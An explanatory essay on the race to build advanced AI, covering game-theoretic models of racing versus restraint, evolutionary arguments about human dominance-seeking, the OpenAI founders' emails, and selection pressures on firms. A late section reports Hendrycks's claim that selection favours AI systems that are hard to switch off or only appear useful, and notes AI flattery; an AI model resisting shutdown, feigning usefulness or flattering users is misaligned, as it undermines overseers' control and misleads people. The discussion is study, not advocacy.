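# Competition for dominance and human cooperation in the race to build advanced AI

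## What dominance, cooperation and an AI race mean

An AI race is a contest in which developers or states gain by reaching more capable AI first, and can move faster by giving up safety. Many people in the industry now openly say they are in one. They disagree about what drives it and whether the competitors could hold back together. In this debate, restraint means any choice, made alone or by agreement, to go slower or more safely than a developer could.

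In July 2026, 1,171 employees of rival AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. The signers included some of the people with the most say over the pace of AI, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The statement says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone at once.

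Only a few companies are in the race. The American ones at or near the front are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta. All five, with Google signing for DeepMind, joined the chipmaker Nvidia in a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to work toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The companies are subject to two governments, and the American one has mostly resisted binding rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a reason given by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

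### Dominance and prestige

Powerful people may like to win, and winning can mean gaining dominance or prestige. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes the two. Dominance is rank or control that someone obtains by force, threat or the power to harm others. Prestige is rank that others grant freely because of someone's skill or usefulness.

A bully who always gets the back seat of the school bus has dominance, because the other children move out of fear. A neighbour who can fix any car has prestige. People bring her coffee, watch her work in the hope of learning something, and ask her opinion on matters unrelated to cars. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, says that dominance produces fear and avoidance, while prestige produces admiration and a wish to be near the person.

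The same person can have both. Zeng and colleagues point out that a leader whom people follow freely gains a coalition, which can punish the disloyal and threaten outsiders. Skill can also bring wealth or office, which give control over what happens to other people.

An AI company could move from prestige to dominance in the same way. If customers and researchers choose it because its model is the best available, it has prestige. If its lead grew until it could disable a rival's defences or dictate terms to a government, it would have dominance, whatever its founders originally intended. An engineer who wants to build the best model and a state that wants to leave its adversary defenceless are both trying to come first, but only the state is seeking dominance.

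### Three causes of racing

A desire for dominance is only one possible cause of a race. Arguments about AI often conflate it with two others, selection and incentives, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The familiar explanation for the race is motive: founders, investors or heads of state want to stand above others, and they push for speed because being first would put them there. If that is the problem, the remedy is to change who holds power and how much they hold. Examples include a board that can dismiss a chief executive, rules that keep any one person from deciding alone, and colleagues who refuse to go along.

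Selection can produce a race without any such appetite becoming more common. If ten firms start at equal size, and nine careful ones grow by half each year while one aggressive one doubles, the aggressive firm makes up about two-thirds of the industry after ten years, even though nobody has changed their mind. Game theorists study the same process in populations where players with higher payoffs "reproduce" faster, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. Dismissing the aggressive founder helps only until another firm discovers the same way to grow. A lasting remedy has to stop recklessness from making firms grow faster, for instance through liability for accidents, safety rules that bind every firm, or customers and investors who take their money elsewhere.

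Incentives alone can lead a developer to race, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone and its industry is too young for selection to have had much effect. If it slows down and its rival does not, it loses customers and influence, and the dangerous system gets built anyway. A kind and public-spirited executive could reach the same conclusion, so better character at the top does not solve this problem. Solving it requires changing the incentives, through penalties or a binding agreement, or changing what each side expects the other to do.

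One way to tell the causes apart is to imagine replacing every chief executive with a modest one. If the race stopped for good, the cause was the previous executives' motives. If it stopped but gradually returned over the years as faster firms crowded out slower ones, the cause was selection. If the new executives resumed racing within a week, after learning their firms' situation, the cause was incentives.

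Nobody can run that experiment, and the signatories' own account is weak evidence. They blame the incentives created by competitive pressure. They may well be right, but a person who loved being on top would also have reason to blame the situation. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, raised a related doubt in September 2026, saying that technology companies have long issued public messages that their lobbyists then work against. Axios reported that his example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The causes can also reinforce each other, since an industry that rewards aggressive firms will tend to promote aggressive people.

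### Two games

Incentives are the easiest of the three to state exactly, because game theory is designed to describe them. In the table below, two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
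| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraint and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only its own. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game in 1950. Its name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, no matter what the other does.

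Now change the payoffs a little.

**Stag hunt**

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game is called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the other then gets nothing. (In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Here, racing alone is worth slightly more than racing together. Skyrms also counts this variation as a stag hunt in *The Stag Hunt*.) If B restrains itself, A now does best by restraining itself too, getting 4 rather than 3. If B races, A does best by racing, getting 2 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and although both players prefer mutual restraint, A's best choice depends on what it expects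 B to do.

How confident does A have to be? Let p be the probability, as A sees it, that B will restrain itself. Restraint gives A 4 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its average payoff is 4p. Racing gives 3 with probability p and 2 the rest of the time:

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. At 75% confidence, A expects 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing, so it restrains. At 60%, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3p from restraint and 1 + 4p from racing, so racing is better for every value of p.

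A threshold of two-thirds is fairly demanding. If two developers know nothing about each other, and so each assumes a 50% chance that the other will hold back, both will race, even though both would rather hold back together. Game theorists call racing the "risk-dominant" equilibrium in such a case.

The threshold depends on the stakes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, or in their words a "trust dilemma", because it would bring a risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of wrecking liberal democracy even in the country that won. They add that the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each side needs, so methods of checking on a rival could be far from perfect and still work. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the payoff for mutual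 racing falls from 2 to 0.5, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-third. But if that payoff stays at 2 and the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −4, the threshold rises to six-sevenths. Restraint is harder to justify the worse it is to be left behind than to race together. A government that expects to come through a race more or less intact, but dreads being at its rival's mercy, will want a great deal of assurance before it slows down.

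### Why it matters which game it is

In a stag hunt, information can be enough to secure cooperation. If A can see that B is holding back, A has no reason to race, so inspections and openness help even without punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when the players move one after the other, the first can cooperate and the second will then want to follow. The stag hunt is the most favourable setting for a plan like the one in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The essay presents them as the key to verifying any promise to pace development, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

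In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the same step achieves nothing by itself. A rival who can see that Anthropic has slowed down does best by racing, for a payoff of 5. Cooperation then requires someone to change the payoffs. A government can do this for companies, but states have no authority above them, which is why *Keep the Future Human (2023)* holds that peacefully stopping a race between countries would take unprecedented international coordination. Cooperation is also possible without an enforcer, because developers choose again with every new model. When the game goes on indefinitely, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium, provided each side can tell what the other has done.

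Observers disagree about which table fits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* took the standard view that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman reached the opposite conclusion about states. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

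Much of the disagreement is about what a developer gets by racing while its rival holds back. If any racing in the earlier prisoner's dilemma brings some chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with 0, racing alone is worth 5 only if the disaster does not happen. Once the chance of disaster passes 40%, racing alone is worth less on average than the 3 each side gets from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The 40% figure depends entirely on the payoffs chosen for the table, but the direction of the effect is more general. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which uses a much richer model of two profit-seeking firms, finds that, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are possible when it is moderate, and only pacing is when it is high.

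Each developer's choice depends on how dangerous it believes the race is, and the two may disagree. One developer that thinks the risk is low is enough to cause a race, even if the other wants to avoid it. If A puts the chance of disaster at 10% and B puts it at 60%, A expects to do better by racing whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but B can see that A will race, so B races too.

This also makes it hard to tell from the players' behavior whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Bessent said that the United States cannot pause because China will not, which a government would say in either game. In a prisoner's dilemma, Washington would keep racing even if it were certain that Beijing had stopped, whereas in a stag hunt, good evidence that Beijing had stopped would give Washington a reason to stop too.

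## The argument that humans evolved to seek dominance

The payoffs in a game table show how much a developer gains by coming first. They do not explain why anyone would want to come first so badly. One explanation starts with human evolution:

1. Among our ancestors, people of high rank left more surviving children than people of low rank.
2. Natural selection therefore left humans with a motive to gain rank and defend it.
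3. People in whom this motive is strong tend to reach the top of organisations.
4. The leaders of AI companies control a technology that promises more rank than anyone has ever had.
5. So they will race to build it, even if they think it is dangerous.

Maner and Case (2016) set out the first two steps of the argument in *Dominance and Prestige*. They say people want high rank because, over many generations, those who had it got more food, more mates and more control over their own lives, and so left more descendants. A good deal of evidence supports both steps. The later steps, which extend the argument to AI companies, are weaker.

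### Did rank lead to more children?

The best evidence on the first step comes from societies without modern industry. In 2016, von Rueden and Jaeggi assembled 46 studies of men's fertility in 33 such societies. Zeng and colleagues reanalysed these studies, measuring dominance by physical formidability and prestige by hunting success. Men who scored higher on either had more surviving children. The effect sizes were 0.18 for dominance and 0.30 for prestige. At these values, they are nearly the same as ordinary correlations, so squaring them gives the approximate share of the variation in men's number of children associated with each trait, which is about 3% for dominance and 8% or 9% for prestige.

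Those shares are small compared with those in some other primates. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) reports that rank accounts for about half the variation in reproductive success among male baboons. Still, a small advantage can change a species if it lasts for thousands of generations and the trait behind it is heritable, so the 3% figure does not refute the argument. The gap between 0.18 and 0.30 also does not show that prestige increased reproductive success more than dominance did. Lecture slides from the University of Utah, *Status-seeking, competition, & risk*, note that von Rueden and Jaeggi found similar effects across their measures of status.

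Strength is also a rough measure of dominance, since a strong man can carry more meat home as well as frighten his rivals. Some studies of single societies measure dominance more directly. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, researchers counted a man as dominant if he could win a fight against another man. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that dominant men had more children within marriage for their age. So did prestigious men, whose children were also less likely to die young. Zeng and colleagues note that among the Chabu of Ethiopia, men whom others feared had more marriages over a lifetime but not clearly more surviving children. Among the BaYaka, central African foragers, *Polygyny without wealth* found that a man's popularity in gift-giving games predicted whether he had several wives.

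The argument also depends on what life was like before farming, and some of its supporters undercut it on this point. Maner and Case hold that until the end of the last ice age, about 13,000 years ago, human groups settled rank almost entirely by prestige, because members acted together against anyone who tried to seize it. If that is right, most of human evolution favored people who were useful, and the taste for dominance is largely inherited from earlier apes. Ronay gives an economic reason for the same pattern. The Hadza of Tanzania share their food and carry what they own from camp to camp, so a bully has little to take. By contrast, the Yanomamö of Brazil and Venezuela hunt along particular river bends where game gathers, so a man can gain by fighting to control one.

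Zeng and colleagues think dominance mattered throughout, although group norms forced people to coerce each other more subtly. If the ice-age story is right and farming brought dominance back, we would expect reproduction to have become more unequal once people had land and herds to monopolise. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* compared 90 populations and found roughly the same inequality among foragers, herders and farmers. This seems to count against the story, but the paper offers another explanation, which is that norms of monogamy may have held inequality down where wealth would otherwise have increased it.

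### What kind of motive evolution left

Even if high rank helped our ancestors reproduce, natural selection could have produced either a desire for dominance itself or other desires that often lead to the same behaviour.

Children provide some evidence of an inborn readiness for dominance. Zeng and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of six to ten months expect the larger or stronger party to get its way, and dozens of studies in which children as young as two form pecking orders. In one study of German children aged eight to eleven, pairs played with a toy that both wanted. Some children got it by helping and giving advice, and others did equally well by pushing, grabbing and insulting. But infants can expect the stronger party to win without wanting to win themselves, and the German children may have been seeking only the toy, not dominance over their partners.

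Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain's social drives, doubts that humans evolved anything as abstract as a drive to be dominant. Genes have to shape a brain before it has learned what rank is. A taste for sugar could evolve more easily, because the tongue can detect sugar. Byrnes's *Social status part 2/2* points out that no special drive is needed to explain why people like being in charge. A leader can choose when to eat if she is hungry and what to talk about if she is curious. Control helps with nearly any goal, and people can learn that from experience. Byrnes does propose some narrower inborn drives, including one to feel feared, which he thinks is far stronger in some people than in others.

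*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, an essay on an online forum, gives some support to the opposite view. It points out that people spend decades pursuing status, even though its markers change completely from one culture to the next, and that they seek reputation even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. This would be hard to explain if evolution had given them only a taste for certain looks or postures. Byrnes replied that the drive begins with a simpler reward, which a person feels when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about them. With experience, similar situations, such as praise from strangers online, come to produce the same reward. He also suspected that the dispute has no clear answer, because "status" may just be our name for whatever people ended up pursuing.

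This difference could affect how the head of an AI company behaves. A chief executive who wanted dominance for its own sake would want to come first regardless of what others thought. One who wanted control only as a means to some other goal, such as curing cancer, might accept someone else achieving that goal. One who mainly wanted the approval of other researchers would race while they admired speed, but might slow down if they came to admire caution. The argument that humans evolved to seek dominance fits only the first executive well.

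### Hanson's stronger claim

The economist Robin Hanson gives competition a much larger role. In his account, early humans used weapons and language to create norms against hitting, threatening, bragging and forming factions. These norms let people live in larger groups with less violence. But the foragers who did best praised the norms in public while plotting with allies in private. Detecting such plots and hiding one's own took intelligence, so covert competition drove much of the growth of the human mind.

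Hanson sees this as part of a general pattern: harsh competition drives most of evolution, and the cooperative parts of life adapt to it. In his view, predators evolved bigger brains than their prey, war shaped farming societies more than anything else did, and capitalism has done the same to industrial ones. If he is right, seeking dominance is one of the main functions of human intelligence, and we should expect dominance-seeking to look like public service.

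Some findings fit this argument. The psychologist Patricia Hawley, whose work Zeng and colleagues review, found that the children best at getting what they wanted mixed aggression with conspicuous kindness. *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* describes an experiment in which people could pay to make a threat to their group look worse than it was. Those in privileged positions spent a larger share of their money on this than others did. Doing so gave them an advantage over their groupmates but put the group at risk.

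These studies show that people sometimes compete while claiming to serve the common good, but not that such competition drove the evolution of the human mind. Hanson does not measure how strongly evolution favoured plotting over, say, learning from an expert how to make poison arrows, and Zeng and colleagues give such learning a central place in human evolution. Hanson's claim is also hard to test on any particular person. A chief executive who calls for restraint might be sincere or might be using the call to gain an advantage, as a skilled forager would have done, and the theory fits both.

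### Who reaches the top

The third step of the argument is about leaders rather than people in general. Zeng and colleagues cite a 14-year study by Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020), which found that dominant and aggressive behaviour helped people gain power at work. But the study also found that selfish, combative people did not end up with more power than others, because their bad relationships with colleagues cancelled out the benefit of their aggression.

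Other evidence suggests that people gain influence through both dominance and prestige. Maner and Case report that when Cheng and colleagues had small groups of strangers solve a problem together, people whom the others rated as dominant or prestigious tended to get their way, and the two ratings were unrelated. In a large survey by Durkee and colleagues, responses from several countries suggested that being able to harm others gave people little or no influence after accounting for their ability to help. Cheng and colleagues objected that the survey's wording made people think of prestige, and that some translations of "social influence" meant "reputation". When they reanalysed the data, they found that dominance contributed to influence, but less than prestige did.

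These are mostly studies of people who rise within a group. Several leaders of frontier AI companies founded or co-founded them, so they needed to persuade investors and talented researchers to back them rather than win a promotion. That probably favours overconfidence. Ronay reviews evidence that people choose overconfident leaders because they cannot easily tell overconfidence from ability. In his simulations of repeated elections, candidates became steadily more boastful and the most competent one became less likely to win. In a race, overconfidence may be worse than a desire for dominance, because a founder who underestimates the danger will race with a clear conscience. As the earlier example of two developers with different estimates showed, one such founder can be enough to make the others race too.

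### What leaders do when they might lose their place

The best-known experiments on leaders' motives are the five in *The essential tension between leadership and power* (2010), by the psychologists Jon Maner and Nicole Mead. Volunteers first rated themselves on statements that measured their dominance motivation, such as "I like to give orders and get things going", and on statements about wanting admiration, which measured their prestige motivation. The experimenters then made some volunteers leaders of a small group, with power over the task and the other members' pay. They told some leaders that their position was secure and others that roles could change depending on how everyone performed, without saying how they would change or who would decide. A third set of volunteers worked in groups of equals.

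In one experiment, leaders learned that a group member was unusually good at the puzzle the group was about to solve. Leaders who were high in dominance motivation and might lose their position tended to make that person the timekeeper, a job with almost no influence. In another, too many people had turned up, and the same kind of leader sent the skilled member home and kept an inept one. In a third, such leaders kept the most useful clues to themselves. Leaders with secure positions did none of this, however high their dominance motivation. Leaders high in prestige motivation put the group first even when their position was at risk, and overall most leaders served the group.

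Maner and Case's review gives the direction of these results but not the effect sizes. It does give figures for one follow-up, Mead and Maner's *On keeping your enemies close*. Volunteers high in dominance motivation placed their chairs about 5 inches from a talented subordinate when their leadership was insecure, and about 25 inches away in a group of equals. They seem to have wanted to keep an eye on a rival.

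The follow-ups that support the pattern most directly come from the same laboratory. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of attempts to repeat published studies, lists 137 papers from the journal that published Maner and Mead's experiments, but not their paper. The catalogue may have missed a replication. But most of the papers it lists from 2008, two years earlier, have at least one failed replication, so some caution is warranted. *Who Cries Wolf* offers indirect support, as does *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless*, which found that people in powerful positions showed bodily signs of threat when they could lose those positions.

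Even if the results hold up, they do not directly predict what will happen with AI. The selfish leaders made their groups worse at the task. A chief executive who behaved like them would sideline his best researcher and hide information from his engineers, which would slow his company down.

The selfishness also disappeared when the experimenters told volunteers that their group was competing with another. Leaders high in dominance motivation then gave the talented member an influential role. AI companies have rivals, so the closer parallel is a domineering chief executive who works hard for the company's success. This parallel predicts racing, but only because the executive's group is the company. Nobody in the experiments had to choose between their group and everyone outside it.

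Maner and colleagues (2007) let volunteers bet some of the $5 they had earned on their own performance at a task. Those high in dominance or prestige motivation bet less when they were put in charge, whereas others bet more. In a second experiment, which used a different test of risk-taking, leaders high in both motives became especially cautious if they could lose their position. Fear of losing rank can therefore make people careful. It may not do so in an AI race, because a leader whose rivals are catching up has to keep advancing to stay ahead.

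A board that can dismiss a chief executive is a check on a leader who seeks dominance, but it also creates the insecurity under which the volunteers in these experiments behaved worst. The experiments are too artificial to count against such boards. They do suggest that a board should watch for what an insecure leader might do to keep his job, such as withholding information from directors.

Prestige does not guarantee good behaviour either. Maner's *Publications* page lists a 2018 paper on prestige-oriented leaders who put being liked ahead of their group's performance. A scientist can also race to get credit for making a discovery first, without wanting to control anyone.

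### The founders' emails

In 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded. The case made many of the founders' early emails public, providing rare evidence of what some AI founders wanted.

The emails show that fear of one company's dominance was a reason for founding OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In June Altman proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. In early 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, because he believed it had a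 philosophy of one mind ruling the world.

By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and some now had the same fear about each other. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he added that this would change quickly as the board grew. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on behalf of himself and co-founder Greg Brockman that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Musk had told them he did not want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was very important to him. Sutskever reminded him that they had started OpenAI partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive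 mattered so much to him.

These emails show people arguing over who would be in charge. They don't prove that the founders wanted to dominate, because someone who wants to stop another person from dominating can behave in exactly the same way as someone who wants to dominate.

Suppose that racing raises a founder's chance of coming first from 20% to 50%, and that if she does not come first, a rival will. If she wants to dominate, she might value her own victory at 10 and her rival's at 0. Racing is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her. If she only wants to stop her rival from dominating, she might value her own victory at 0 and her rival's at −10. Racing makes the rival's victory 30 percentage points less likely, which is also worth 3. The same drawbacks would therefore deter her in both cases.

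The two founders would respond differently to a reliable deal under which nobody builds the technology. The founder who fears a dominator would sign, because that founder values the outcome at 0, the same as winning. The founder who wants to dominate would refuse, because even without racing she had a 20% chance of winning, which was worth 2 to her. A verified agreement can therefore remove the defensive motive but not the desire to dominate.

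The 2017 negotiation was a little like such an offer, since it asked each founder how much control he would give up. Sutskever naturally concluded from Musk's answer that Musk wanted control. But Musk may have wanted it because he trusted himself more than anyone else to prevent a dictatorship, and Sutskever was not a neutral observer. People also dislike being dominated even when they don't fear a catastrophe. Hanson, in *Status Explains Lots*, thinks resentment of domination is the main emotion behind regulating business and taxing the rich. That resentment can unite a small band against a bully, but in 2015 it helped to produce OpenAI, another competitor in the race to build advanced AI.

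### From groups to individual chief executives

The argument's last step is incomplete even for a leader who wants to dominate. Building powerful AI raises his rank only if he can control it. If he believed the AI would probably escape his control, he would have a selfish reason to stop. The argument therefore holds only if leaders want dominance and also believe they can control the AI they build.

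We also can't infer a particular person's motives from a group average. Suppose, in the argument's favor, that leaders of AI companies average one standard deviation above the general population in dominance motivation, and that their scores are normally distributed with the same spread. About 16% of them would still be below the population average. Among five such leaders picked at random, the chance that at least one was below it would be about 58%, and we could not use evolutionary history to identify which.

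The same spread helps the argument in another way. Under those assumptions, each leader has about a 39% chance of being in the top tenth of the population for dominance motivation, and the chance that at least one of the five is in that group is about 91%. An industry could therefore contain a determined dominance-seeker even if most of its leaders were fairly ordinary in this respect, and one developer that will not slow down can be enough to keep the others racing. Whether the others keep racing depends more on what they would lose if that developer won than on their own desire for rank.

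## The argument that competition selects for dominance whatever people want

As in the earlier example of ten firms, an industry can become more aggressive simply because its aggressive firms grow faster, whatever the people in them want.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case that this process will shape AI in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for evolution by natural selection:

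- **Variation:** the members of a population differ.
- **Retention:** later members resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential success:** some variants spread faster than others because of their differences.

The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to companies. AI developers differ in how long they test a model before releasing it. Each tends to keep its habits from one model to the next, because it keeps much of the same staff and code. If early release brings in customers, developers that test less grow faster. Hendrycks expects companies that give more of their work to AI to outcompete those that give it less, much as a clothing company with industrial looms would outcompete one that insisted on hand looms. He also thinks a firm willing to break rules when it can get away with it has an advantage over one that never does, because it has more options.

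### A market with two kinds of firm

Suppose cautious firms and fast firms each start with half of a market. The cautious firms grow by 20% a year and the fast firms by 50%. After five years, the cautious group is 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times its original size and the fast group is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times. The fast firms then hold 7.6 / (7.6 + 2.5), or about 75% of the market, even though no firm has changed how it behaves.

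The result depends only on the ratio between the two growth factors, 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. A rule can therefore change the fast firms' share a great deal if it slows only those firms, but it has no effect on their share if it slows every firm in the same proportion.

| Rule | Cautious firms grow by | Fast firms grow by | Fast firms' share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 75% |
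| A levy that takes a tenth of every firm's size each year | 8% | 35% | 75% |
| Moderate penalties for unsafe releases | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Heavy penalties for unsafe releases | 20% | 10% | 39% |

If the heavy penalties start only after five years without a rule, the fast firms will already have 75% and will take almost 13 more years to fall back to half. By the time the penalties start, these firms may also have the money to lobby against them.

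Accidents can act as a penalty if they harm the firm that causes them. Suppose accidents close one in five fast firms each year but no cautious ones. The fast group then grows by an average factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 a year, the same as the cautious group. But a disaster that ruined fast and cautious firms alike would give neither group an advantage, so selection would not lead the industry to avoid such disasters. The worst AI accidents could be of this kind.

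### Rönn's Darwinian demons

Kristian Rönn applies the same three conditions beyond AI. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, a summary of his book, he uses "Darwinian demons" to mean selection pressures that reward short-sighted behaviour and cause widespread harm over time. For example, universities that reward frequent publication get more unreliable research. Small countries that cut taxes to attract capital push others to do the same, and public services lose money. Rönn expects some countries to drop AI safety rules to attract companies, much as tax havens cut taxes. He wants people to spend less time blaming "bad apples" and more time examining the conditions that produce them.

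His main example is overfishing. Every crew does better by exceeding its quota, whatever the others do, so the stock collapses, as the cod did on the Grand Banks off Newfoundland. This could happen in two ways. Honest crews might go bankrupt, leaving only those that overfish, which would be selection. Or they might see what was happening and start overfishing themselves, which would be a response to incentives. Rönn treats both as one phenomenon. The difference matters to anyone writing the rules, because a crew that expects inspectors next month can change its behaviour by then, whereas selection works only as fast as firms grow and fail.

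The same ambiguity affects his example of social media. He writes that when one platform introduced a feed that never ends, competitors had to adopt it to stay relevant. The feature spread because managers copied it, and the platforms that copied it survived.

### Selection or imitation?

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two. Give each firm a score z, which is 1 if the firm is fast and 0 if it is cautious, and let w be the factor by which it grows in a year. Weighting each firm by its size, the change in the industry's average score is

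Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term measures selection and is positive when fast firms grow more than cautious ones. The second measures how much the firms themselves change. In the first year of the example, average growth w̄ is 1.35 and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, so the first term is about 0.056. The second term is zero, so the fast share rises from 50% to 55.6%.

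Suppose instead that all firms grow at the same rate, but one in nine cautious firms sees its rivals speeding up and joins them. The fast share again rises to 55.6%, but this time the first term is zero and the second accounts for the whole increase. Someone who looked only at the industry's average conduct could not tell the two cases apart.

For AI companies, the second term is probably larger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues, without measuring an actual race, that competing companies all invest less in safety than they would like and yet keep similar positions relative to one another. If that is accurate, selection has little effect, since it works by changing those positions. This account fits the behaviour of volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), who were more likely to choose an unsafe move after a rival had just made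 one.

The small number of frontier companies is another reason for doubt. If two of five firms are reckless and growth depends on luck alone, the fastest-growing firm will be reckless 40% of the time, so one success is weak evidence that recklessness helps a firm grow. The industry's youth matters less than it might seem. When firms already differ, selection can sort them within a few years, as the worked example shows, though it needs many generations to build a complicated trait out of small changes.

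Investors can both select among AI developers and change how those developers behave. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points to frontier AI companies' multi-billion-dollar valuations and rising pay for talent, and warns that fierce competition may distort how they weigh the costs and benefits of developing AI responsibly. A company that cannot raise money cannot buy enough computing power, so investors help select which developers remain at the front. But founders also know what investors want and can change their plans before the next funding round. This change in behavior happens faster than selection, and it can make a whole industry hasty even if no company goes bankrupt.

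Hendrycks moves between the two. He imagines military leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, and a 100% chance of losing a war if only their enemy uses them. They may well take the risk. The leaders are responding to their situation, and nothing in the example has evolved.

Even if imitation explains most of the race so far, the public is no safer. Once every firm has copied the fastest, selection stops because there is no variation left, but every firm is now racing. The distinction between imitation and selection still matters in practice, because firms that copy each other can also become more cautious together if caution becomes an advantage.

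### From companies to the AI systems themselves

Hendrycks makes the larger claim that selection will act on AI systems as well as on the companies that make them. AI systems vary in their goals and abilities. Developers build new ones from old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. People also copy some systems far more than others.

Hendrycks expects the systems that spread most to be selfish, meaning that they will act in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they have any intentions. For example, a company might use two AI systems, one that an engineer can switch off in a minute and another so entangled with payroll, orders and security that switching it off would halt the business for a week. The second is more likely to be there next year, even if nobody designed it to resist shutdown.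 He also thinks selection will favour systems that only appear useful, since customers pay for what they can see.

He believes that competition has already made AI less controllable. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Later systems taught themselves and were much harder to understand, but developers accepted this because the systems worked better. AI generations can be very short, so any such trend could move far faster than biological evolution.

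### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit their parents' traits, and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet most breeds are gentle, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses one meaning of natural selection to show that it will happen to AI and a narrower one to predict the outcome. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants do better than others, but selfish creatures tend to come from blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing.

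For them, the test of domestication is who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build, keep and release, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild and reproduced. Developers also constantly borrow ideas from one another and sometimes redesign whole systems, so AI lineages are more tangled than animal ones and change in larger jumps. These differences make AI evolution less like the process that produced lions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers have selected AI for the opposite of dominance. It warns of flattery by systems so eager to please that they confirm users' unhealthy beliefs.

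Boudry and Friederich claim only that people who control how AI systems reproduce are unlikely to breed a desire for dominance into them by accident. They do not think domestication makes AI safe. An army could, for example, breed a weapon that is perfectly obedient and very good at killing.

A natural objection to the breeding analogy is that AI developers are competing with each other. A developer that insists on testing its model thoroughly may lose customers to a faster rival, whereas a dog breeder can insist on gentle animals and stay in business. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that people under competition often select whatever keeps them competitive, not what they would ideally choose.

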